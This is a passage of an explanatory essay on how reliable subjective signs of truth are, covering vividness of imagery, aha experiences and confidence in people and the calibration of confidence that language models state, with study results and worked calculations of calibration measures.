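Psychologists can test marks such as vividness by counting how often the representations that have them are true. They know what was on the screen or which answer was right, so they can make a modest external comparison that their participants can't.

### Perky's hidden lantern

In 1910 the American psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a spot on a wall and imagine an object there, such as a banana. Without telling them, she used a hidden magic lantern, an early slide projector, to cast a faint picture of the same object on the spot. According to Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, the participants all mistook the pictures for their own mental images. Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* quotes Perky's conclusion that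 imagining must have much in common with everyday perception.

Later attempts to repeat her result had mixed success. One reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), is that people who do many trials work out what the experimenter is testing and change their answers.

The psychologist Sydney Segal did use many trials, and showed a stimulus on half of them. *Imagery* (Reeves, 2026) reviews her work. In one experiment, imagining something lowered people's *sensitivity* from 2.74 to 1.70. Sensitivity measures how far apart the signals are with and without a stimulus, in units of their random variation. At zero, a person can't tell the two apart. Distraction doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss. In later experiments, it lasted four or five seconds after people cleared the image from their minds, and it disappeared if they imagined the object behind the stimulus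 instead of on top of it.

Reeves thinks that imagery strengthens a matching signal but also adds noise, which grows with the signal. On this account, imagery helps people see very faint things but makes clearer ones harder to see.

### One trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming avoided the problem of repeated trials by giving each person only one critical trial. They recruited 400 people online and asked them to imagine a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes tilted to the left or the right, while watching flickering noise. After each of ten trials, participants rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 (not vivid at all) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing). The first nine trials contained only noise. On the tenth, a real grating gradually appeared until it was barely visible. It tilted the same way as the imagined grating for some people and the opposite way for others. Participants then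 said whether a grating had been on the screen or they had only imagined one.

The experiment tested three models against each other. Suppose the grating on the screen has a strength of 1, the imagined grating has a strength of 2, and people judge a grating to be real if its strength is above 2.5.

- If people keep the two sources separate, the real grating has a strength of 1 whatever they imagine, and they miss it.
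- If people discount whatever they intended to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a matching image lowers the strength of the real grating to 1 − 2 = −1. They are then even less likely to notice it.
- If the two sources mix, matching gratings have a combined strength of 3, and people judge that the grating is real. Gratings with different tilts don't add up, so neither reaches 2.5.

When the gratings matched, 41 percent of people said there had been a real one, compared with 25 percent when they differed. In the matching group, people who said "real" rated the vividness of their imagery on that trial at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who said "imagined". Only the mixing model predicts both results.

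Dijkstra and Fleming calculated the 41 and 25 percent after excluding 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. When the imagined and real gratings differed, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so anyone who took the imagined grating for a real one was excluded. The two percentages therefore show how often people correctly reported the grating on the screen. People were right more often when they imagined a matching grating, but partly because they mistook the imagined grating for the real one.

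Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment, in which no grating ever appeared, to rule out the possibility that the surprised participants had rated the real grating instead of their imagery. They kept recruiting until 40 people had wrongly said that the grating they imagined was real, and the analysis included 339 people in total. On the last trial, the people who made this mistake rated their imagery at 2.80, and those who correctly said "imagined" rated theirs at 2.29.

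The ratings from the earlier trials help to interpret both results:

| Average vividness | Said "real" | Said "imagined" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching grating, earlier trials | 2.11 | 2.48 |
| Matching grating, last trial | 3.12 | 2.16 |
| No grating, earlier trials | 2.78 | 2.24 |
| No grating, last trial | 2.80 | 2.29 |

In the first experiment, people who said "real" rated their imagery a full point more vivid when the grating appeared, as expected if they were adding what they saw to what they imagined. In the second, people who said "real" had reported equally vivid imagery on earlier trials. So people with vivid imagery are more likely to think that they saw something, but the second experiment doesn't show that an unusually vivid image on the last trial misled them. Some people may also be more inclined than others both to give high ratings and to say "real".

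### The reality threshold

Dijkstra and Fleming call the level at which people start to judge a signal real the *reality threshold*. They suggest that people rarely confuse imagination with reality in daily life because mental images are usually too weak to reach it. This is close to Hume's view that ideas are fainter copies of impressions, and it would make vividness a useful sign that something is real. But the model implies that a strong enough image would be indistinguishable from perception. That is an extrapolation, since the experiment used barely visible gratings rather than clearly visible objects.

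The threshold may depend on what people expect. Projected pictures were uncommon in Perky's time, so her participants may have needed a much stronger signal before concluding that they were seeing one. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest this as one explanation for her result, and her small sample as another. In Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, Dijkstra also said that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not think it is real, because pink elephants don't exist. If so, people also test for coherence, as Kant recommended for dreams.

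Reeves also doubts that vividness is the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects. He adds that people with very vivid imagery show a slightly smaller loss of sensitivity than people with moderate imagery, which is hard to explain by vividness alone. He therefore uses "strength" to mean a combination of features, including plausibility and how much a person can control the image.

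Locke and Berkeley used involuntariness to tell sensations from imaginings, and its modern counterpart is control. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that neither control nor richness of detail can separate the two in every case. Images sometimes come to mind unbidden, and people control part of what they perceive by directing their attention. Someone imagining whether a couch will fit through a door may leave out its colour, but someone who wants to avoid food like the meal that made them ill needs to imagine its taste and appearance in fine detail. They conclude that both features can only indicate how likely it is that an experience is of something real.

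It also explains why people can confuse imagination with perception. To work out whether the couch will fit, the brain needs what it has learned from perception about how objects look when they turn. Keeping a second copy of this knowledge just for imagining would be very wasteful, so the brain uses one system for both and occasionally mixes them up.

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for the threshold in the brain. People in a scanner imagined tilted stripes while looking for faint stripes on a screen, which appeared half the time. The fusiform gyrus, a brain region near the temples, was active both when people saw stripes and when they imagined them. Its level of activity predicted whether people thought the stripes were real, even when they had only imagined them. According to Scientific American, another region,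 the anterior insula, seems to turn this level into a yes-or-no judgment.

In the example above, a total strength of 3 could come from a real grating of strength 1 and a mental image of strength 2, or from a real grating of strength 3 alone. If people judge only by the total, they can't tell these cases apart. The scans don't yet show that people judge this way, because brain activity can predict a judgement without causing it. Dijkstra's group plans to stimulate the region to test whether its activity causes the judgement.

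The result may not extend to richer kinds of imagination either. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes a study of eight people who imagined various scenarios during more than 60 hours of scanning. Imagination and perception overlapped most at later stages of processing, after the brain has turned sensation into meaning.

### Confidence that moves with the mistake

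Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, found in three experiments that people report a faint grating more readily while they imagine a matching one. A person who mistakes an imagined grating for a real one might still sense that something is wrong and be less sure than usual. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people's confidence takes this bias into account.

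The analysis covered 102 people in one experiment and 111 in another. In each of 288 trials, they decided whether there was a grating and how sure they were. They imagined the grating they were looking for in a third of the trials, one with the opposite tilt in another third, and nothing in the rest. Imagining the matching grating lowered their *criterion*, a measure of how strong a signal they needed before they said yes. It fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, in the same units as sensitivity.

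In the second experiment, people's confidence in their yes answers rose when they imagined the grating, from about 51 to 54 on the study's scale. In the first experiment, it did not clearly change. If people had known that imagery was adding to what they saw, they should have been less sure of their yes answers and surer of their no answers, just as someone who knows that a thermometer reads high will discount a high reading.

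The standard statistical tests were therefore inconclusive. The evidence for a lack of insight comes from a model of how people turn the strength of a signal into a confidence rating. In both experiments, the model's best estimate was close to the value expected if people made no allowance for the bias, but the margins of error are wide enough that they may have made a partial allowance.

If people base both their answer and their confidence on the same mixture of seeing and imagining, an error in that mixture affects both, so they cannot use their confidence as an independent check on the answer.

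People had some general awareness of the effect. After the second experiment, the researchers asked participants how imagining the same grating had affected their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 meant no effect and higher numbers meant more reports of gratings. The average reply was 68, which is in the right direction, but the people who thought they had been most affected were not reliably the ones who had been (the correlation was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero). The question also told people which effect to think about, so they may have worked out a sensible answer without noticing anything during the task. And because they were asked only once, at the end, their replies can't show what they knew on a particular trial.

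### When an answer suddenly feels right

People sometimes find the answer to a problem suddenly, with a feeling of pleasure and certainty that psychologists call an *aha* or insight experience. The experience convinces them that they have found the truth, often before they can say why. Clear and distinct perception, as Descartes described it, is also convincing, but he thought it required careful attention.

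People who feel an aha when solving a puzzle are, on average, more likely to be right. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, gave people anagrams to solve within 15 seconds. In their first sample, people reported an aha for 36 percent of the anagrams. They apparently solved 23 percent of all the anagrams with an aha and 14 percent without one, so they solved about 64 percent of the anagrams that gave them an aha and about 22 percent of the others. Earlier studies found a similar advantage with other kinds of puzzle, and in one of them people who squeezed a device harder during an aha were more likely to be right.

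Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether the aha feeling also makes people believe unrelated claims. They wrote 15 claims about the world that nobody can prove or disprove, and scrambled the last word of each. For example, a participant might see "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" and try to unscramble the last word, "illusion". Participants then saw the whole claim, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether they had felt an aha while solving the anagram. A control group rated the same claims without anagrams. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,500 people and repeated it on another 1,500. In a later experiment, some people solved the anagram on its own and saw the claim only after a ten-second delay.

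| Average truth rating | With an aha | Without an aha |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 |
| Second sample | 7.34 | 6.52 |
| Later experiment, no delay | 7.54 | 6.60 |
| Later experiment, ten-second delay | 6.20 | 6.02 |

The effect is small, an estimated 0.23 standard deviations or so in the first sample. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a claim with an aha moment would be rated higher than a claim without one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

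It is also uncertain whether the aha causes the belief or results from it. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily, and so feel an aha. The delay would remove this effect too, because participants given the delay solved the anagram before they saw the claim. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that the claims people believed most produced no more ahas than the claims they believed least. But this compares each claim's average across people, and different people believe different claims.

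The comparison between groups in the later experiment is less open to this objection, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. People who solved the anagram as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.94, compared with 5.98 for people who had the delay and 5.90 for people who rated the claims before doing any anagrams. Completing a claim by solving a puzzle therefore seems to make it more believable, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the feeling of insight from that of the rest of the experience. Another weakness is that the researchers analysed fewer than half of the 1,564 people they recruited, partly because they left out anyone who had an aha on every anagram or on none.

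Nobody knows whether the claims in these experiments are true, so the experiments can't show that aha moments made anyone's beliefs less accurate. An earlier experiment used claims with known answers, such as that lithium is the lightest metal. According to *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), solving an anagram in a claim made people more inclined to believe it, whether it was true or false, especially if they felt an aha.

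### How to produce a false insight

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to make people feel an aha for a wrong answer. They had 150 students study a list of words such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve four anagrams. For one anagram, the trap, they arranged the letters of "endanger" to look like "gardener", which shares all but one of its letters. Students gave a wrong answer with an aha on 37 percent of the traps, compared with 7 to 9 percent of the other anagrams.

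A second experiment, with another 150 people, varied separately whether people had studied a related list and whether the letters were in the misleading order. People had false insights on 24 percent of the traps with both, 12 percent with the related list alone, 7 percent with the misleading order alone and 9 percent with neither.

False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average intensity was 5.81 for false insights and 6.12 for true ones in the first experiment, and 5.43 and 6.06 in the second. Individual ratings varied by about two points around these averages, so a person who rates an insight at 6 can conclude very little from that rating about whether it is true.

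The traps also made ahas, which usually signal a right answer, less reliable. With one of the two sets of word lists, students solved only 4 percent of the traps correctly but had false insights on 39 percent, so at least nine out of ten ahas on those traps were wrong. A mark that is informative on average can fail in a particular setting, as vividness did for the woman whose family kept retelling its stories.

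The experiment doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers designed the traps to mislead. The students also couldn't compare the letters of "gardener" with the anagram, which disappeared from the screen as soon as they pressed a key to answer. A comparison would have shown that an R was missing.

### Ideas that have no right answer

McGuinness and colleagues asked whether insight is as good a guide to creative ideas as it is to puzzles. They gave 100 people two tasks. In one, people looked for a word that goes with three others, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". In the other, they thought of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, people rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. They also rated how confident they were in the word or how creative they thought the idea was. Two judges, who didn't see these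 ratings, also scored the ideas for creativity.

In the word puzzles, a person's stronger insights usually went with right answers (average correlation 0.59). In the creative task, the correlation between insight strength and the judges' scores was only 0.16. For each extra point of insight, people rated their own idea 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while the judges rated it 0.08 points higher. McGuinness and colleagues call this inflation the *aha glow*.

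The two correlations measure slightly different things. The word puzzles had correct answers, but the creativity of the ideas was a matter of judgment, and two other judges might have scored them differently. This may explain part of the gap, although the two judges agreed fairly well. People also rated their insight in the word puzzles after finding an answer, so some may have reported a strong insight because they could see that the word fitted.

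The same paper reanalyses diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had kept for two weeks. Each evening they described their most creative idea, rated it from 1 to 7 and noted whether it had come with an aha moment. Six months later they rated the ideas again. The writers' average rating for their aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, but the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that insight is more reliable in physics because physics problems tend to have one right answer.

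The diaries are weaker evidence than the puzzles, because the writers and physicists were judging their own ideas both times. The physicists' ratings of their other ideas also rose, from 3.16 to 3.80, so the rise was not specific to their aha ideas. After six months, the writers still rated their aha ideas higher than their other ideas, whose rating had reached 4.33. The feeling of insight had led them to overrate their aha ideas, but it may still have indicated which ideas were better.

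### Confidence and the majority

People who feel sure of their answer to a general-knowledge question are usually more likely to be right than people who feel unsure. The psychologist Asher Koriat showed that this depends on which questions the experimenter asks. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008) and later work, he gave people questions with two possible answers and compared their confidence with how many others had chosen the same answer. People who chose the majority answer were more confident than those who didn't, even on questions that most people got wrong.

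Koriat explained this by supposing that people think of a few considerations that favour one answer or the other, choose the answer that most of them favour, and feel more confident the more those considerations agree. People with a similar background draw on much the same considerations. Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sydney is larger and more famous, so perhaps 70 percent of the considerations people might think of favour it. If each person thinks of five considerations at random, about 84 percent of people will answer Sydney, with an average of 3.8 considerations favouring their answer. The 16 percent who answer Canberra will be right but less confident, because an average of only 3.2 considerations will favour theirs.

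On this account, confidence measures how consistent a person's considerations are, and it is a guide to the truth only to the extent that the considerations people share are accurate. Dijkstra and colleagues (2024) cite models that explain confidence in perception similarly.

Confidence is usually a good sign that an answer is right, because most general-knowledge questions don't mislead people the way the one about Australia's capital does. Koriat had to include questions that most people get wrong to find cases where confidence fails, so his results don't show how common such questions are in everyday life. Someone who feels sure that the capital is Sydney can't tell from that feeling that the question is a misleading one. Checking an atlas would help, but asking a few friends may not, since they are likely to have heard more about Sydney than Canberra too.

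## Tests of the confidence that language models state

Researchers test a language model's confidence by asking it a question, having it state an answer and the probability that it is right, and marking the answer against a key. The key provides a limited comparison with something outside the model, as it does in psychologists' tests of people.

### From marked answers to a score

In August 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It stated a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that 87 of the conjectures were clearly stated and still open at the start, and that the model settled nine of these. Open conjectures have no answer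 key, so the researchers used Lean, a program that checks proofs.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

When stated probabilities vary this much, researchers calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from bands like these:

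ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

Here band *i* contains *n*ᵢ of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*ᵢ and accuracy *a*ᵢ. For the conjectures, the sum is (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares every success with every failure. Nine successes and 78 failures make 702 pairs. A success scores one point for each failure in a lower band and half a point for each failure in its own. Each success in the 80–89 band scores 74.5, because 72 failures are in lower bands and five are in the same band. The nine successes total 507.5 points out of 702, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. Khaitan and colleagues got 0.714 using the exact probabilities instead of bands.

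The model's probabilities were about six times too high on average, but its ranking was useful. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures (24 percent) that it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70 (7 percent). With only nine successes, however, the data are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. The design also exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model kept only conjectures that it rated at 50 percent or more, and a rule that keeps high estimates tends to keep overestimates.

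ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bands. Suppose a model states 81 percent for half of its answers and gets 91 percent of them right, and states 89 percent for the other half and gets 79 percent right. If one band covers 80 to 89 percent, average confidence and accuracy are both 85 percent, so ECE is zero. If the bands are five points wide, ECE is 0.10. Khaitan and colleagues used five bands and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten, so small differences in ECE between such studies mean little.

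Faults in the test can look like faults in the model. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, originally reported that the confidence stated by the model GPT-oss-120B barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. But his software had entered 50 percent whenever it couldn't find a stated confidence, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. On the answers that included a confidence, the AUROC was 0.80.

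### Findings from 2022 to 2024

Early results seem to conflict, partly because researchers measured different things. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. But the researchers measured confidence using token probabilities, such as the probability a model gave to the letter of an answer, and did not ask the model to state a percentage.

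*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) tested chatbots that developers had trained further on human ratings of their answers, which tends to make token probabilities less accurate. On three sets of questions, the chatbots' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. Even when stated confidence was the better of the two, it could still be poorly calibrated.

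Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), found that stated confidence was mostly too high. Models tended to give round figures between 80 and 100 percent, perhaps because people often do so in the models' training text. More capable models did better, but their stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their plan. On average the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 59 percent correct, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

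Psychologists have known about this *hard–easy effect* in people since the 1970s. It doesn't require a special bias. Someone who states 80 percent confidence on every question will be overconfident on questions they get right 60 percent of the time and underconfident on those they get right 95 percent of the time. The same happens, to a lesser degree, whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

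To vary only the difficulty of the question, Michael and colleagues told the models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked them to predict the age at death. The models also stated the probability that their prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers could calculate the true probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34 percent, but the true average was just under 10 percent. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did much better than the others, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 compared with 0.15.

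Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and computed Brier scores, which are better when lower and don't require grouping answers into confidence bands. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25 percent confidence each time will score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that Gemini was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that a model can be accurate without being well calibrated, because Gemini's and Claude's scores are the same to three decimal places. The models that were reasonably accurate but scored worse than the random guesser are better evidence.

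Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but its accuracy was 83 percent. When Claude Fable 5 stated 90 percent or more, its confidence averaged 94.5 percent and it was right 94.8 percent of the time. When it stated 80 to 89 percent, it was right only 65 percent of the time, but it gave just 20 such answers.

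Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in marking. Sánchez found that the marking program rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". When irrelevant documents surrounded the relevant ones, the six models stated at least 80 percent confidence in 72 percent of the answers marked wrong. With provisional corrections to the marking, that share fell to about half.

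At the bottom of the range, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 percent and hardly varied, and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. Recalibration can't make such ratings more useful for finding mistakes, just as it couldn't for Ben, who stated 70 percent every time.

### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

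Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's statement of low confidence gives a user information about that model in particular. They used 20 models from seven developers, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the newest, and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics, competition mathematics and scientific programming. Each benchmark had between 421 and 1,000 questions. Before trying to answer each question, the models said yes or no to whether they could. The general-knowledge questions came with Wikipedia passages, and for these the models had to say whether they could answer without the passage.

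Two models can agree about which questions are hard and still give different replies, because one says yes more readily. Suppose both rank ten questions in the same order, but the first says yes to the easiest eight and the second only to the easiest four. They disagree about four questions, and the first model says yes to all four. Moran and Whiting used a statistic called the *tetrachoric correlation*, which estimates how closely the underlying rankings agree from the models' yes-or-no replies.

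On the general-knowledge questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in the models' underlying confidence. The models differed mainly in the point on this scale at which they stopped saying yes. A shared scale was also prominent, though less dominant, on the questions about academic subjects and law. The replies about mathematics and programming did not fit the method's assumptions well, so Moran and Whiting treated those results as exploratory.

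The shared scale was only a rough guide to which questions the models could answer. For general knowledge, a question's position on it correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale of actual success. Moran and Whiting then removed the questions that almost all or almost none of the models got right, and those that almost all or almost none said they could answer. The correlation fell to 0.23, which means the models had mostly been recognising the very easy and very hard questions.

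The most direct test compared pairs of models that were asked whether they could answer each question. If the replies reflect each model's own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions where Claude's reply is yes and Gemini's is no, and worse where the replies are reversed. Moran and Whiting measured the correlation between the two models' difference in confidence and their difference in performance. It averaged 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for competition mathematics, and even these small correlations disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy. Differences in overall accuracy can produce a positive correlation when the stronger model often answers yes and the weaker one often answers no, even if neither reply depends on what that model can do with the particular question.

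One mathematics benchmark was an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that persisted among models of similar accuracy. But this correlation came from pairs in which only one model had been specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before replying.

Moran and Whiting do not count confidence that comes from attempting a task as self-knowledge, because they were looking for an assessment that a model makes without doing the task. That definition is reasonable for their purpose. But trying a problem is an excellent way to find out whether one can solve it, so confidence based on an attempt may be more useful to a user than a forecast.

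Finally, they chose a typical model for each benchmark, asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and used the share of yes replies as a graded measure of its confidence. They compared this with the average reply of all the models. They also built a simple statistical classifier based on features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in the model's reasoning about whether it could answer. The table gives the AUROC of each method for predicting whether the model's answer was right.

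| Questions | Model | Its own 20 replies | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Competition mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
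| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own replies did. This alone doesn't show that the model lacked *privileged access*, which is information about itself that an outside observer with the same input wouldn't have. Averaging many judges cancels out some of their individual errors, so a group can beat a judge who has private information. Comparing the models in pairs avoids this problem. The classifier also had an advantage, because it was trained on marked answers. Its success with law questions shows that the model's reasoning contained signs of failure that its yes-or-no replies didn't reflect.

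The design does not measure the confidence that a model states after answering. Moran and Whiting did ask the model afterwards whether it could have answered correctly without the extra information, but only about questions it had got right. Its replies therefore can't show whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A yes-or-no reply also doesn't distinguish 55 percent confidence from 95 percent.

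A shared scale of difficulty can still be useful, because low confidence on a question that is hard for every model is a good reason to check the answer. But if Claude is confident about a question and Gemini is not, the results give a user little reason to prefer Claude's answer.

### Confidence stated with or after the answer

Cacioli compared 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six groups of subjects. The models stated their confidence as a percentage with each answer. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the models, confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones in applied and professional subjects (0.75) and did so worst in formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66). The models made the most mistakes in the applied subjects, so difficulty doesn't explain this pattern in any simple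 way.

The average pattern across models is more trustworthy than the results for any one model. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random and compared each model's pattern across subjects in the two halves, the typical correlation was only 0.16. Most of the apparent strengths and weaknesses of individual models would therefore probably change with a new set of questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, but this difference may not be a good reason for users to ignore its confidence about science.

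Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A model's AUROC on that test did not predict its AUROC with percentages (the rank correlation was 0.00). The tests used different questions and different ways of stating confidence, and either difference could explain the lack of correlation. Moran and Whiting's findings about yes-or-no forecasts therefore may not hold for percentages.

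A newer model can get a higher AUROC in two ways. It can become less confident about its remaining mistakes, or it can stop making the mistakes about which the older model was confident. Cacioli separated the two by looking at questions that the older model had got wrong with at least 70 percent confidence:

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Mistakes corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
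|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 35% | −7.9 points |

Gemma mostly improved by getting more answers right. When the newer Gemma missed a question that the older one had got right, it stated 91 percent confidence on average. Claude corrected fewer of its mistakes but stated less confidence in the wrong answers that remained.

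Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may be a better way to predict its mistakes. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including their ability and the effort the task had required. For most models, a rating other than confidence, usually effort or ability, best predicted mistakes. On average, the best rating's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10 higher than that of confidence.

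Part of that gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, since one will often beat confidence by luck. But luck doesn't explain well why effort came out ahead so often. A rating of effort can be useful without describing any real exertion, because it may reflect how hard the question looks, as the shared scale of difficulty does.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common ways of scoring models encourage them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Developers who train or select models for high scores on such benchmarks will tend to get models that guess.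 Moran and Whiting make the same point about training that rewards only correct answers, since admitting uncertainty earns no more than a confident mistake.

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the confidence threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right then scores an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

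The usual scoring better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why they state 98 percent confidence when they should state 80. It ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and honestly state 30 percent without losing any points. The scoring gives the model no reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't correct exaggeration either.

### Training confidence on known outcomes

Developers can reward accurate confidence by including the stated confidence in the model's score. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right and states 70 percent, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 90 percent, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Stating the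 true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues added this penalty to the usual reward for correct answers. On questions like those used in training, which required combining several facts, the model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model after ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. The penalty also improved calibration on other kinds of questions, but the calibration error there was larger.

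Earlier work had found the same partial transfer. Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained GPT-3 to state confidence that matched its success rates on some kinds of arithmetic problem, and it stayed moderately well calibrated on other kinds. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and the predictions were still informative on new tasks but less well calibrated. A model may therefore learn to tell harder questions from easier ones in a new subject without further training, but it needs marked answers from that subject to get the percentages right.

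The same model can need a different confidence correction in each language. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested the token probabilities of two models, Qwen and Jais. The study used marked answers to set the *temperature*, a number that makes extreme probabilities more moderate. The best temperature for Jais was 3.4 in English and 5.7 in Arabic. On a question with two options, the English correction would lower a probability of 95 percent to 70 percent, and the Arabic one would lower it to 63 percent. The correction removed most of the calibration error, but Jais's AUROC was at most 0.60, so its confidence was still of little use for finding mistakes.

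### Abstention in models from late 2026

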